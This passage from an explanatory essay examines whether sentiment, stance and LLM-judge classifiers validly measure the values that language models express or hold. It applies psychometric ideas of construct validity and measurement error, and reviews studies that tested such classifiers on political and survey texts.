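# Do sentiment and stance classifiers validly measure what language models value?

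## What tone and stance scores are, and what would make them valid

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about immigration, abortion, housing and war in ordinary prose. Researchers and AI companies often want to know which values those answers favour. They may have thousands of answers, so they leave most of the reading to a *classifier*, which here means any program that assigns texts to categories or scores. It might rate each answer as cheerful or gloomy, for or against a policy, or kind or unkind to a group. The researchers average the results and conclude, for example, that a model leans left or sides with one country over another.

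That conclusion is about the model, but the score describes only a text the model produced. Psychologists have faced the same problem since the early twentieth century. They can't directly observe a person's anxiety or attitude to the church, so they score something they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire, and then try to show that the score follows the trait and not some habit in how the person answers questionnaires. *Construct validity* is their term for the extent to which a score measures the concept its users say it measures. Most of the tools for judging scores of model text come from that literature.

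### One answer and three scores

Suppose that someone asks a model whether a city should cap rents. Here is an answer, invented for illustration, as are the scores that follow it:

> Soaring rents are a crisis for many families, and displacement does lasting harm. Some economists fear that a cap may shrink the supply of housing. On balance, a modest cap is probably worth trying, though the evidence is still mixed.

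The oldest method is a *word list*, or lexicon. A researcher lists positive and negative words, and a program counts the matches. If "crisis", "harm" and "fear" are on the negative list and "worth" is on the positive one, the answer has three negative words and one positive word among its 40, for a slightly negative net score of −2/40, or −0.05.

A *trained sentiment classifier* is a neural network fitted to texts that people have labelled positive, neutral or negative. It takes word order and context into account. For this answer, it might return a 60% probability of "negative", 30% for "neutral" and 10% for "positive".

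An *LLM judge* is a large language model instructed to label or grade text. The researcher asks it to rate the answer's position on capping rents from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly in favour), and it returns +1.

Two of the programs score the answer as negative and one scores it as positive, and none of them is wrong, because the answer is gloomy about rents and mildly in favour of capping them. Adding "not" before "worth trying" should move the judge's score from +1 to −1, while the word list still finds three negative words and one positive. Deleting "on balance", "probably" and the remark about mixed evidence from the original answer may well raise the judge's score to +2, again without changing the word-list matches. A researcher who had only the judge's scores could not tell whether the rise from +1 to +2 came from a stronger preference for rent caps or from blunter wording.

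### Sentiment, stance and their neighbours

*Sentiment* is how positive or negative a text's language is overall, whatever the text is about. *Stance* is the position a text takes for or against a named target, such as a policy or a person. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, and treats sentiment as a separate dimension. The tweet "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" has positive sentiment and a negative stance towards Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but hardly any sentiment. Either an enthusiast or a dejected voter who sees Biden as the least bad option could have written it.

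Stance labels also depend on what the labeller knows. In a widely used set of tweets that Burnham discusses, human labellers marked praise for the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision as "against" Trump. Another tweet expressed a similar view, but its labellers marked it "neutral", apparently because they did not know that Trump had quarrelled with the network. A classifier without that information will also label the tweet "neutral".

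*Regard* is how favourably a text presents a social group, rather than how cheerful its wording is. A sentence claiming that the members of some group "make wonderful, cheerful servants" has pleasant words but low regard. *Hedging* is wording that softens or balances a claim, such as "may", "some argue" or a list of opposing views. *Register* is the style of language that fits a situation, such as formal, warm, brief or academic. A *refusal* is an answer that declines the request. Researchers have to find refusals, then decide whether to count them as neutral, drop them or report them separately. To find them, *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, used fixed rules that search the beginning of each response for refusal phrases.

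An *expressed value* is a value that a reader or classifier finds in a model's text, with no claim about what produced it. A *disposition*, by contrast, is a stable tendency of the model to favour some outcomes or considerations over others across situations. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the general form of a claim about dispositions in people: those who have the attribute will, "in situation X, act in manner Y", with a stated probability. This form does not mention feelings or consciousness, so researchers can apply it to software without settling what, if anything, a model experiences.

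Expressed values are worth measuring in their own right. If an assistant tells a million people that rent caps are worth trying, that matters to housing politics regardless of what the assistant would do in other settings. But it is a mistake to report a measurement of expressed values as a finding about dispositions.

### How the classifiers work

Word lists go back to the General Inquirer, a 1960s program that counted words from a list of thousands of entries. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, compares the main methods by the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires. An advantage of word lists is that anyone can check which words produced a score. But they depend on exact matches, so a list containing "worthless" misses "unworthy". Simple counts also generally ignore negation, hedges and words of degree, which can matter a great deal, as the rent example shows.

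Developers build a trained classifier by taking a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and adjusting it on examples that people have labelled for the task. Burnham puts the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, and a new topic may need a new classifier. A variant called *natural language inference* needs no new training. It takes a text and a hypothesis, such as "the author supports rent caps", and estimates whether the text implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. But it relies on the literal meaning of the text, so it can miss, for example, that "come and take it" signals support for gun ownership among American conservatives.

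LLM judges are the most flexible of the three kinds. The researcher defines the concept in the prompt, and the judge can draw on background knowledge about gun slogans and broadcasters. LLM judges are also the hardest to inspect. A judge can give a reason for each label, but Low and colleagues point out that the reason may sound plausible without describing how the judge produced the label.

### From the text to the model

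The claim that a model favours rent caps depends on three inferences. The first is from text to score, where the main danger is noise, since the same judge might return +1 on one run and 0 on the next. The second is from score to expressed stance. This inference is sound if careful readers of the answer would agree that it mildly supports a cap, but it would be wrong to read the word list's −0.05 as opposition to rent caps. The third is from expressed stance to disposition. It requires that the answer come from a tendency that would also show up under other wordings, in other languages and in choices with consequences. Even a classifier that labelled every answer correctly could not establish this, because the answers might lean one way as a result of house style or the phrasing of the question.

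In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) tested whether an LLM judge's scores of people's writing matched the views those people reported in a survey. The writing was 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. The judge scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. Five separate runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.994 or more. But the scores barely correlated with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

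The judge may have read the documents correctly, since its prompt measured how prominent a concern was in a public document, whereas the survey measured how strong the concern was. Business associations stressed AI risks more in their submissions than in their survey answers, while public authorities showed smaller or reversed gaps. Given this pattern, the scores probably tracked what organisations choose to emphasise in front of a regulator, and would mislead only a researcher who took them for privately reported attitudes. A language model's answer is also text for an audience, and developers have trained the model to address that audience in a certain way, so there is good reason to look for the same gap there.

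### A measurement model

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate measurement error with a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the ruler is unbiased, the errors cancel out over many measurements and the average approaches the true height. On dating sites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error depends on gender. Collecting more profiles does not remove this error, and comparing men's and women's stated heights exaggerates the difference between them.

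For stance scores it helps to split the error into parts with names:

**S = aV + bH + cT + dG + error**

Here S is the score and V is the disposition the researcher wants to measure. H stands for hedging and register, T for the tone of the topic, and G for the classifier's own bias, such as a tendency to label doubtful texts as supportive. The weights *a* to *d* determine how strongly each part affects the score, and the final term is random noise. In the rent example, T pushed the word list's score below zero because people write about rent crises in gloomy words. H kept the judge's score at +1, when a blunter text with the same recommendation would have got +2. A good measure of disposition has a large *a* and small *b*, *c* and *d*.

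The formula is a simplification. Hedging tends to move a stance score towards zero, so *b* would have to be negative for supportive answers and positive for hostile ones. A more complete formula would multiply V by a factor that shrinks as hedging grows, but the simple version is enough to show what happens when someone compares two language models.

Let models A and B answer the same questions, and let the same classifier score both. If T and G are the same for both, they drop out on subtraction:

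**S(A) − S(B) = a[V(A) − V(B)] + b[H(A) − H(B)] + error**

The hedging term drops out only if the two models hedge equally. Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, that both models have the same mild preference for rent caps, V = 1, and that model A hedges at 0.2 and model B at 0.7. Leaving T, G and noise aside, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3. A looks more than twice as supportive, but the difference comes entirely from hedging. Asking more questions would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove this difference. The *mean lean*, the average stance score over many answers with neutral answers counted as zero, has the same weakness by design, because a model that often declines to take sides gets many zeros, which pull its average toward zero.

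Models differ considerably in H. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how often models volunteer caveats or counterarguments when a user has asked for one side of a political question. The rate was 27% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 30% for Grok 4.3, 37% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 42% for Claude Opus 4.7. Refusals ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. The paper attributes the counterargument rate to the developer's choice of style and treats it as largely independent of whether a model handles both political sides alike. If that is right, ranking these models by raw stance score would partly rank them by how often their developers want them to add caveats.

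The other two terms do not always cancel either. T cancels only when both models have answered the same questions, and they no longer have once refusals are dropped, because each model refuses different ones. *Poli-Bias* states that its bias index without refusals and rejected premises covers a different subset of questions for each model, so it can compare a model with itself but not with the others. G cancels only when the classifier treats both models' prose alike. A classifier that scores formal writing as neutral will give the more formal model too low a score, much as the dating sites inflate men's heights more than women's.

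### Kinds of validity

Psychologists first tried to validate scores by checking them against an outside standard, such as behaviour. *Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts that standard, and it can be all a user needs. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who does not care whether applicants are good at moving wooden blocks, but will use a block test that predicts good work. They introduced *construct validity* for cases where no available standard adequately represents what is being measured. The values of language models are such a case, because nobody has a record of a model's true position on rent caps, for example, to check the scores against.

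Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if the claim is only about sweat. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The anxiety claim gains support if scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45 in the example) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but not with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a concept its *nomological net*, and an interpretation of a score is supported when the score relates to other measures as the net predicts.

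They also described a contamination that looks much like hedging. On one test of skill in interpreting data, scores depended heavily on whether people tended to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", regardless of what the item was about, so the test partly measured caution.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Whether an LLM judge is valid therefore depends on what its scores are taken to mean. "This answer mildly supports rent caps" may be a valid reading of a +1 while "this model favours rent caps" is not. Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. One is *construct underrepresentation*, where the measure is too narrow, as when a few questions about rent stand in for economic values in general. The other is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores vary for reasons unrelated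 to the concept, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. In the formula above, H, T and G could all be sources of construct-irrelevant variance.

However, whether hedging is irrelevant depends on what the scores are claimed to measure. Messick uses the example of skill in communicating mathematics, which is irrelevant to "mathematical knowledge" but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, hedging is irrelevant to support for rent caps but part of even-handedness. A researcher has to say whether hedging is part of what they are measuring before looking at the scores.

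Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and *discriminant validity* if it does not agree with measures of different things. Testing both requires at least two traits and two methods, because every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the method used to measure it. The researcher measures each trait by each method and puts all the correlations in one table. Part of a table they took from a 1934 study of schoolchildren shows how this works. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The figures in parentheses are *reliabilities*, the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result.

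| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If the classmates' ratings measured courtesy, they should agree with the other measure of courtesy, but the two correlate at 0.13. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, nearly as high as each rating's reliability, so the classmates were mostly reporting whether they liked the child.

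The same table would be informative for language models. A researcher could measure support for rent caps and support for a carbon tax across twenty models, once with an LLM judge on free text and once by *forced choice*, where the model must pick one of the given options. If the judge's two scores correlated at 0.7 with each other but at 0.1 with the forced choices on the same policy, the judge would mostly be measuring something common to all of a model's prose. Hedging would be the first explanation to check.

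Agreement between text-based measures cannot reveal this by itself. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment on whether chatbots change people's attitudes, scored the stance of 1,209 conversational turns with a GPT judge and two embedding methods, which represent the meaning of texts as numbers. The three sets of scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.73. But the shifts in each person's text stance correlated only modestly with the attitude change they reported in a survey when the GPT judge scored the text, and not significantly when the embedding methods did. Jacobs and Wallach warn more generally that agreement with another measure that nobody has properly validated can give a false sense of security, because both may share the same fault.

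*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations in a nomological net do not make a test valid unless both conditions hold. This account is practical for language models because researchers can intervene on a model in ways that they cannot on a person. They can train it towards a known leaning and see whether the score changes to match. This is also a strong form of *known-groups check*, which tests whether a measure distinguishes cases whose true difference is known in advance. Cronbach and Meehl's example was an attitude scale that separated churchgoers from people who stayed at home. They noted that the match should not be perfect, because going to church and having a favourable attitude to it are different things.

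### The ceiling that noise puts on a correlation

Validity studies usually correlate the score with another variable, and random noise lowers these correlations. In 1904, Charles Spearman worked out how much it lowers them. The derivation here follows the textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*.

Write an observed score x as a true score t plus an error e that averages zero and is unrelated to t. The variances then add up: var(x) = var(t) + var(e). The reliability of x is the share of its variance that comes from the true score, var(t)/var(x). Do the same for a second measure y, and assume that its errors have nothing to do with those of x. The noise then adds nothing to the covariance of x and y, but it does inflate both of their variances, and the observed correlation comes out as

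**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)**

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a stance score has a reliability of 0.49 and a behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.81, the ceiling is √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63. Even if both measured exactly the same disposition, a study would find a correlation of 0.63. With these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.42 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.42 / 0.63, or about 0.67. A weak observed correlation may therefore reflect noisy measures rather than the absence of a relationship.

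Averaging several answers raises the ceiling. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of n comparable measurements, each with reliability r, has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Averaging four answers instead of using one would raise the reliability from 0.49 to about 0.79, and the ceiling in the example to about 0.80.

None of this addresses systematic error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to LLM judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. If a model hedges the same way every time, H is perfectly repeatable, and the reliability formula counts it as "true score". If two measures share a bias, their errors are no longer independent, and the observed correlation can even be too high.

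The consultation study shows how the ceiling can also help rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. The judge's scores had a reliability of at least 0.994 over repeated runs. If we assume that the survey items had a reliability of only 0.5, the ceiling would be about 0.70. The highest correlation that Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found was 0.18, and noise in the scoring cannot explain a gap that large. However, the 0.994 figure comes from rescoring the same documents, so it doesn't measure how similar a second submission by the same organisation would be. Likewise, running a judge five times on one answer from a model doesn't measure how much the model's next answer will vary.

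### What there is to measure

Researchers on language models disagree most about Borsboom and colleagues' first condition, that the attribute exists. They hold three views, and each sets a different standard for a valid score.

On the most modest view, a model's values are patterns in its output. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, write that language models do not "hold" values as people do, but that their outputs may consistently support or contradict human values. A score is then valid if it matches what competent readers find in the text, and if the texts are a fair sample of what the model produces in use. The judge's +1 for the rent answer meets the first condition if readers agree that the answer mildly supports a cap. The sampling condition is harder to meet than it looks. Friedman and colleagues prompted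 GPT-4 to write comments for and against standardised tests in college admissions. Their method found that the two sets judged the tests in opposite ways but shared a concern for fair admissions. These findings described the comments correctly, but they don't show what GPT-4 tends to write when nobody assigns it a side.

A more ambitious view is that a model has an underlying preference structure, a more or less consistent ordering of outcomes that shapes both its answers and its choices. This structure should affect both the model's *stated preferences*, the priorities it reports in the abstract, and its *revealed preferences*, the priorities implied by its choices in concrete cases. Forced-choice experiments test whether models' choices are coherent enough to fit such an ordering. On this view, a valid text score has to predict choices that were not used to produce it. It should rise when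 training strengthens the preference and stay the same when training changes only the style. The +1 would count as evidence about the model only if the model also tended to pick the rent cap over rival housing policies when it had to choose.

Others doubt that models have any stable values apart from the prompt and the role they are playing. Recent results give this view some support. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested two widely used models on the same political topics, using both fill-in-the-blank templates and more natural prompts written by another model. The stance estimates differed systematically between the two formats, even when the topic and the user's apparent stance were the same, and the difference was clearest when the user was neutral. The templates overstated the model's lean in the direction suggested by the phrase in the blank. *Navigating the digital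 spectrum* (2026) found that models placed themselves near the political centre, but their answers to the separate propositions of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, put them on the libertarian left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote on Swiss ballot proposals, and Grok and Mistral answered No about as often to progressive proposals as to conservative ones. This looks like an aversion to change or a habit of answering No rather than an ideology.

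These findings fit the sceptical view but do not establish it. Scores may shift between two kinds of prompt because H or T changed while V stayed the same, and people's answers also change with the wording of a question. Cronbach and Meehl reasonably held that if a passing influence, such as telling people to make themselves look good to an employer, swings their test scores over a wide range, that limits how far the scores can reflect typical behaviour. The size of the swing therefore matters, and it varies from model to model. On the Swiss proposals, GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all four languages, while Mistral's and Llama's answers changed greatly.

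If the sceptics are right, a +1 describes one model under one system prompt, in one language and with one wording, and a valid score has to state those conditions. A researcher could still average such scores over the situations that users actually create. The average would be useful information about the product, but it would not predict what the model does in other situations.

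## Tests on human writing, where the author's attitude is known

Researchers can find out what people think of Donald Trump from their votes, their survey answers and the accounts they follow, then check whether a classifier's scores for their tweets about him agree. Language models have no comparable record, so human writing gives the cleanest test of the classifiers.

Some studies ask authors directly about their attitudes. Others use party membership, or estimate a Twitter user's ideology from the politicians and commentators the user follows. Where none of this is available, people read each text and label its stance by hand. Agreement with hand labels can show that a classifier identifies the stance of a text correctly, but only evidence from outside the text can show that this stance matches the author's attitude. Classifiers have matched hand labels much better than they have matched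 outside evidence of authors' attitudes.

### When tone stands in for opinion

Political scientists have often used sentiment scores to measure opinion. Bestvater and Monroe reran three typical study designs in *Sentiment Is Not Stance* (2022) to see how this affects the results.

The first concerned the Women's March, the protests that followed Trump's inauguration in January 2017. An earlier study had scored 2.5 million tweets about the march with VADER, a word list made for social media, and took the mostly positive scores as a sign of broad support. Bestvater and Monroe hand-labelled 20,000 tweets for both tone and stance. They found that VADER had understated support, because many supporters wrote angrily or fearfully about the new administration. According to a classifier trained on the stance labels, approval was so common that even tweets in negative language were more likely to support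 the march than oppose it.

The second design used Mood of the Nation, an American poll that asks people what in politics makes them feel proud, hopeful, angry and worried. From 2016 to 2019, 7,146 answers mentioned Trump. The sentiment label came from the question, with "proud" and "hopeful" counting as positive. The stance label came from the same person's answers to multiple-choice questions about Trump. So if someone was proud of the protests against Trump, the answer had positive sentiment and a negative stance. Across all the answers, the two labels correlated at 0.51.

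Bestvater and Monroe measured accuracy by *F1*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of texts given a label that were labeled correctly, and *recall* is the share of texts that should have the label that were given it. Suppose 100 answers support Trump, and a classifier marks 80 answers as supportive, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.67. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a coin toss between two equally common labels scores about 0.5.

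They compared two word lists with two trained classifiers: a support vector machine, which is an older statistical method that works from word counts, and BERT, a neural network that takes account of context. These are the results for the Trump answers:

| Classifier | F1 on sentiment | Same classifier's F1 on stance | F1 on stance after training on stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder (word list) | 0.668 | 0.633 | – |
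| VADER (word list) | 0.664 | 0.620 | – |
| Support vector machine | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.817 |
| BERT | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.854 |

BERT was clearly better than the support vector machine at recognising sentiment, but this gave it no advantage on stance, because the correlation between sentiment and stance was only 0.51. If each label splits the texts evenly, two labels with correlation *r* agree on a share (1 + *r*)/2 of them, which is about 75% here. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would therefore get the stance wrong in about a quarter of the answers. Doing better would require training the classifier to find something other than sentiment.

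The third design tested a more extreme case, in which sentiment and stance were almost unrelated. It used tweets about the 2018 US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, held after Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault. Both sides tweeted angrily, his opponents about the accusation and his supporters about the delay. In the hand-labelled sample, sentiment and stance correlated at 0.03. BERT reached an F1 of 0.954 on sentiment, its best result in either test, but no sentiment-trained classifier did much better than chance on stance. The versions trained on stance reached 0.935 and 0.938, so the tweets contained enough information to identify the writers' positions.

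Bestvater and Monroe then checked whether the errors would change a study's conclusions. They estimated the ideology of people tweeting about Kavanaugh from the accounts they followed, and tested whether conservatives were more likely to support the nomination. The link was strong with both hand-coded stance and stance-trained classifiers. Three of the four sentiment-based measures showed no statistically detectable link, and the fourth showed a small one. A researcher using these four measures would have concluded that Americans across the political spectrum disliked Kavanaugh.

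A short formula shows how the link disappears. Assume that among people on the same side, tone does not depend on ideology. Then:

**correlation of tone with ideology = correlation of tone with stance × correlation of stance with ideology**

Suppose stance and ideology correlate at 0.6. Tone would then correlate with ideology at about 0.31 (0.51 × 0.6) in texts like the Trump answers, and at about 0.02 (0.03 × 0.6) in texts like the Kavanaugh tweets. Averaging more texts per author doesn't help in the second case, because arguments over an assault allegation are consistently gloomy in tone.

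Sentiment can still be a useful guide to opinion. Film reviewers write to say whether a film is good, so the tone and stance of a review usually agree. But on a new topic, a researcher can't know how closely the two agree without labelling some texts for both.

### Asking a language model for the right thing

A language model can classify text from an instruction alone, without a word list or training set, and many researchers just ask it for "sentiment". *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested how models interpret that word. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B each labelled 2,390 tweets about politicians three times, once for the author's stance, once for emotional tone and once for sentiment, which the prompt did not define.

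For all three models, the stance prompt matched the human stance labels best, the sentiment prompt second best, and the tone prompt worst. The models' "sentiment" labels mostly matched their own tone labels. Burnham estimates that someone who asks for sentiment but wants opinion should expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. On a second set of 2,000 tweets that people had labelled for emotional tone, asking for tone worked slightly better than asking for sentiment. Current models are far more capable and may well interpret "sentiment" differently, but the request is still ambiguous because the word doesn't specify which meaning the researcher has in mind.

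Asking explicitly for stance does not fully solve the problem. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models given such a prompt still tended to mislabel cheerful texts as "support" and gloomy ones as "against". In most of the settings tested, the models that relied more on tone were also worse at detecting stance. The topic's tone, T in the measurement formula, therefore still affects the score.

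Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, tested how much accuracy is possible with a good prompt or extra training. They compared word lists, smaller trained classifiers and two GPT models on tweets from around the 2020 US election. One dataset held 20,442 tweets by members of Congress that mentioned Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The researchers based the benchmark for these tweets on the politician's party rather than the text, assuming that politicians favour their own party's candidate and oppose the other. In a hand-coded sample of 200, the assumed stance correlated with the coded stance at 0.87. The other dataset held tweets by ordinary users, and two people scored each one from −1 to 1.

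VADER's scores for the politicians' tweets about Biden correlated with party at 0.19, and GPT-4o's at 0.80. For tweets about Trump, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.89. GPT-4o again had the highest correlation on the ordinary users' tweets, at 0.78, using a plain stance prompt and no additional training. The older tools did much worse on tweets that mentioned both men. When VADER was used to score stance towards Biden in these tweets, the correlation was −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. VADER relies on a word list, which can't assign an insult to one candidate and not the other. GPT-4o had the same weakness when prompted for sentiment without a named target.

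Further training on hand-scored examples gave the best results overall, but for GPT-4o the gain over a prompt with a few worked examples was often not statistically significant. Training on party labels also helped the GPT models score ordinary users' tweets, even though nobody had scored the training texts individually for stance.

SiEBERT, a neural sentiment classifier, produced the study's widest gap between the parties' average scores, but its scores correlated less well with party than GPT-4o's did. It scored nearly every tweet close to −1 or +1, which widened the gap even though many tweets were on the wrong side. A large difference between known groups therefore does not show that a measure is accurate. GPT-4o's correlation with party was higher for Trump than for Biden. The classifier may be the cause, or party may be a poorer guide to what politicians write about Biden, since the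 difference was not significant on the hand-scored tweets. A researcher who wants to know which of two politicians a text favours has to rule out the classifier as the cause.

In a guide to stance detection, Burnham tested whether the wording of the question affects accuracy by giving a natural language inference classifier nine versions of the hypothesis that an author supports Trump. Its accuracy ranged only from 0.62 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missing context mattered more. Human coders disagreed about 19.5% of the texts that mentioned Trump by name and 34% of those that didn't, and the classifier also did worst on the texts that didn't name him.

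### From the text back to the writer

How well a text reveals its author's attitude depends a good deal on why the author was writing.

The Mood of the Nation result is encouraging because its stance labels came from the respondents' own survey answers, not from readers. BERT's 0.854 means that a few words about pride or worry were usually enough to predict whether the writer approved of Trump. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) also report a favourable result in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*. About 10,000 baseball fans rated a day at the stadium from 0 to 10 and explained their ratings. GPT-4.1 predicted each rating from the explanation alone. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.82, and 67% were within one point. All three researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the scoring, so they had an interest in a good result.

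But the guesses were also about a point too low on average. The error was largest for fans who gave a 7 or 8, whose scores the model guessed 1.6 points too low. Many happy fans used the text box to complain about queues and parking. Language models also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which could explain why the model guessed too low for the happiest fans and too high for the unhappiest. That tendency can't explain why guesses for fans in the 3–6 range were 1.2 points too low. People seem to write about what went wrong even when explaining a good score, so the model ranked the fans well but misjudged how satisfied they were.

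People's public writing can differ from their private opinions. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared 1,129 Americans' tweets with the same people's survey answers about Trump, lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Trained readers labelled the tweets, so classifier error played no part. Excluding people with neutral survey answers, about 30% of those whose tweets were labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had taken the opposite position in the survey. The researchers sampled rare views as heavily as common ones, so the share among all Twitter users is probably lower. Some people had also changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, but two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet the same time apart.

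The largest discrepancy was among neutral respondents. Depending on the topic, the survey classed 8% to 44% of respondents as neutral, but readers recognised almost none of them as neutral from their tweets. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, and that Twitter's norms discourage thinking aloud. Readers found tweets about lockdowns the hardest to judge. Many parents tweeted that they were exhausted by homeschooling, which is weak evidence of whether they thought the schools should have closed. On the 61% of lockdown tweets where neither reader was very confident, their agreement was only 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

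Inner states such as emotions are even harder to read from text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had strangers and language models label the same posts. Measured against the authors' labels, the models had an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author and 0.28 for other strangers. Low scores are unsurprising with 28 categories, but the models did better than the strangers. Agreement with human readers would therefore have been the wrong standard for judging the models, because it could penalize a model for disagreeing with readers who had misunderstood the author.

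All these comparisons measure each person only once. *The persuasive power of large language models* tested whether text scores can track changes in people's attitudes, which is closer to what researchers want when they ask whether training has shifted a model's values. 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or the statement "Social Media Makes People Stupid". The chatbot always argued against the participant's starting view, and participants moved towards its side by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

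The scores from the GPT judge and the two embedding methods correlated at 0.55 to 0.73. On average, all three measures showed participants moving towards the chatbot, and moving more slowly on surveillance. But only the judge's scores tracked the changes that individuals reported, and only modestly, so the measures were not interchangeable even though their averages showed the same trend.

Noise probably explains some of the weakness. Each shift in the text is the difference between two scored messages, and the survey used a single question with six possible answers, so the highest possible correlation was low. The study coded every shift as movement towards the chatbot's side, which avoided making the correlation look much stronger than it was. The chatbot pushed supporters down the scale and opponents up it. If the scores had kept their original direction, text and survey scores would both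 have fallen for one group and risen for the other, so they would have correlated even if neither measure distinguished who within a group moved furthest.

It also showed that a classifier was reacting to the topic. A standard toxicity classifier rated the social media debates as far more toxic than the surveillance debates, and its toxicity scores fell from round to round. When the researchers replaced words from the debate statements, such as "stupid", with neutral paraphrases, the difference between topics shrank by about 90% and the decline disappeared. The scores had fallen because participants stopped repeating the statement, not because they calmed down.

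### What carries over to language models

Classifiers should misread language models' answers in almost the same ways they misread human writing. A word list that confuses anger about Kavanaugh's accuser with opposition to Kavanaugh will make the same kind of mistake on a chatbot's answer about famine relief. Researchers can apply the same remedy by naming the target in the prompt and labeling a sample of the model's answers for both tone and stance to see how far they diverge on that topic.

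The step from text to attitude is harder to check for a language model, because there is no independent survey of its attitudes. A researcher can give the model a questionnaire, but its answers are more output from the same system, shaped by the same training to respond in acceptable ways. People's survey answers are also self-reports, but political scientists can at least compare them with whom people follow and which party they join. People make those choices for their own reasons and mostly without a researcher watching.

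Sample size is also a problem. The human studies correlate scores across hundreds or thousands of authors, while a study of language models may have only twenty models, many of them trained on similar data. With twenty independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the measure could be nearly useless or good. Collecting thousands of answers from each model makes its score more precise but does not increase the number of models in the correlation.

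These studies also tested classifiers mostly on short, blunt texts by people who had picked a side. Bestvater and Monroe's labels had no neutral category, and Joseph and colleagues' readers almost never saw a neutral tweet that they could label with confidence. Developers train assistants to write in a measured tone that few people keep up on Twitter, with caveats and opposing views even when the answer favours one side. We can't tell from an F1 of 0.94 on the Kavanaugh tweets how well the same classifier would separate mild support from deliberate neutrality.

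Length also makes scoring harder. For long documents that contain several positions, Burnham advises scoring the relevant sentences separately, which suits a congressional newsletter. In the earlier answer about rent caps, this method counts the sentence about economists' fears against the cap and the closing recommendation in favour. The average is near zero, although the answer recommends trying a cap.

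## The same outputs scored by different classifiers

One way to check a score is to score the same model answers with a different classifier. The views and hedging in the answers stay the same, so if the conclusion changes, the classifier is the cause. In the measurement formula, V, H and T stay fixed, while G and the classifier's weights on the other terms vary.

Researchers have mostly used this design to study social groups. They ask whether a model writes more favourably about women than men, for example, and whether the answer depends on the scoring tool. The early studies tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are long out of date, but some of the scoring tools are still in use.

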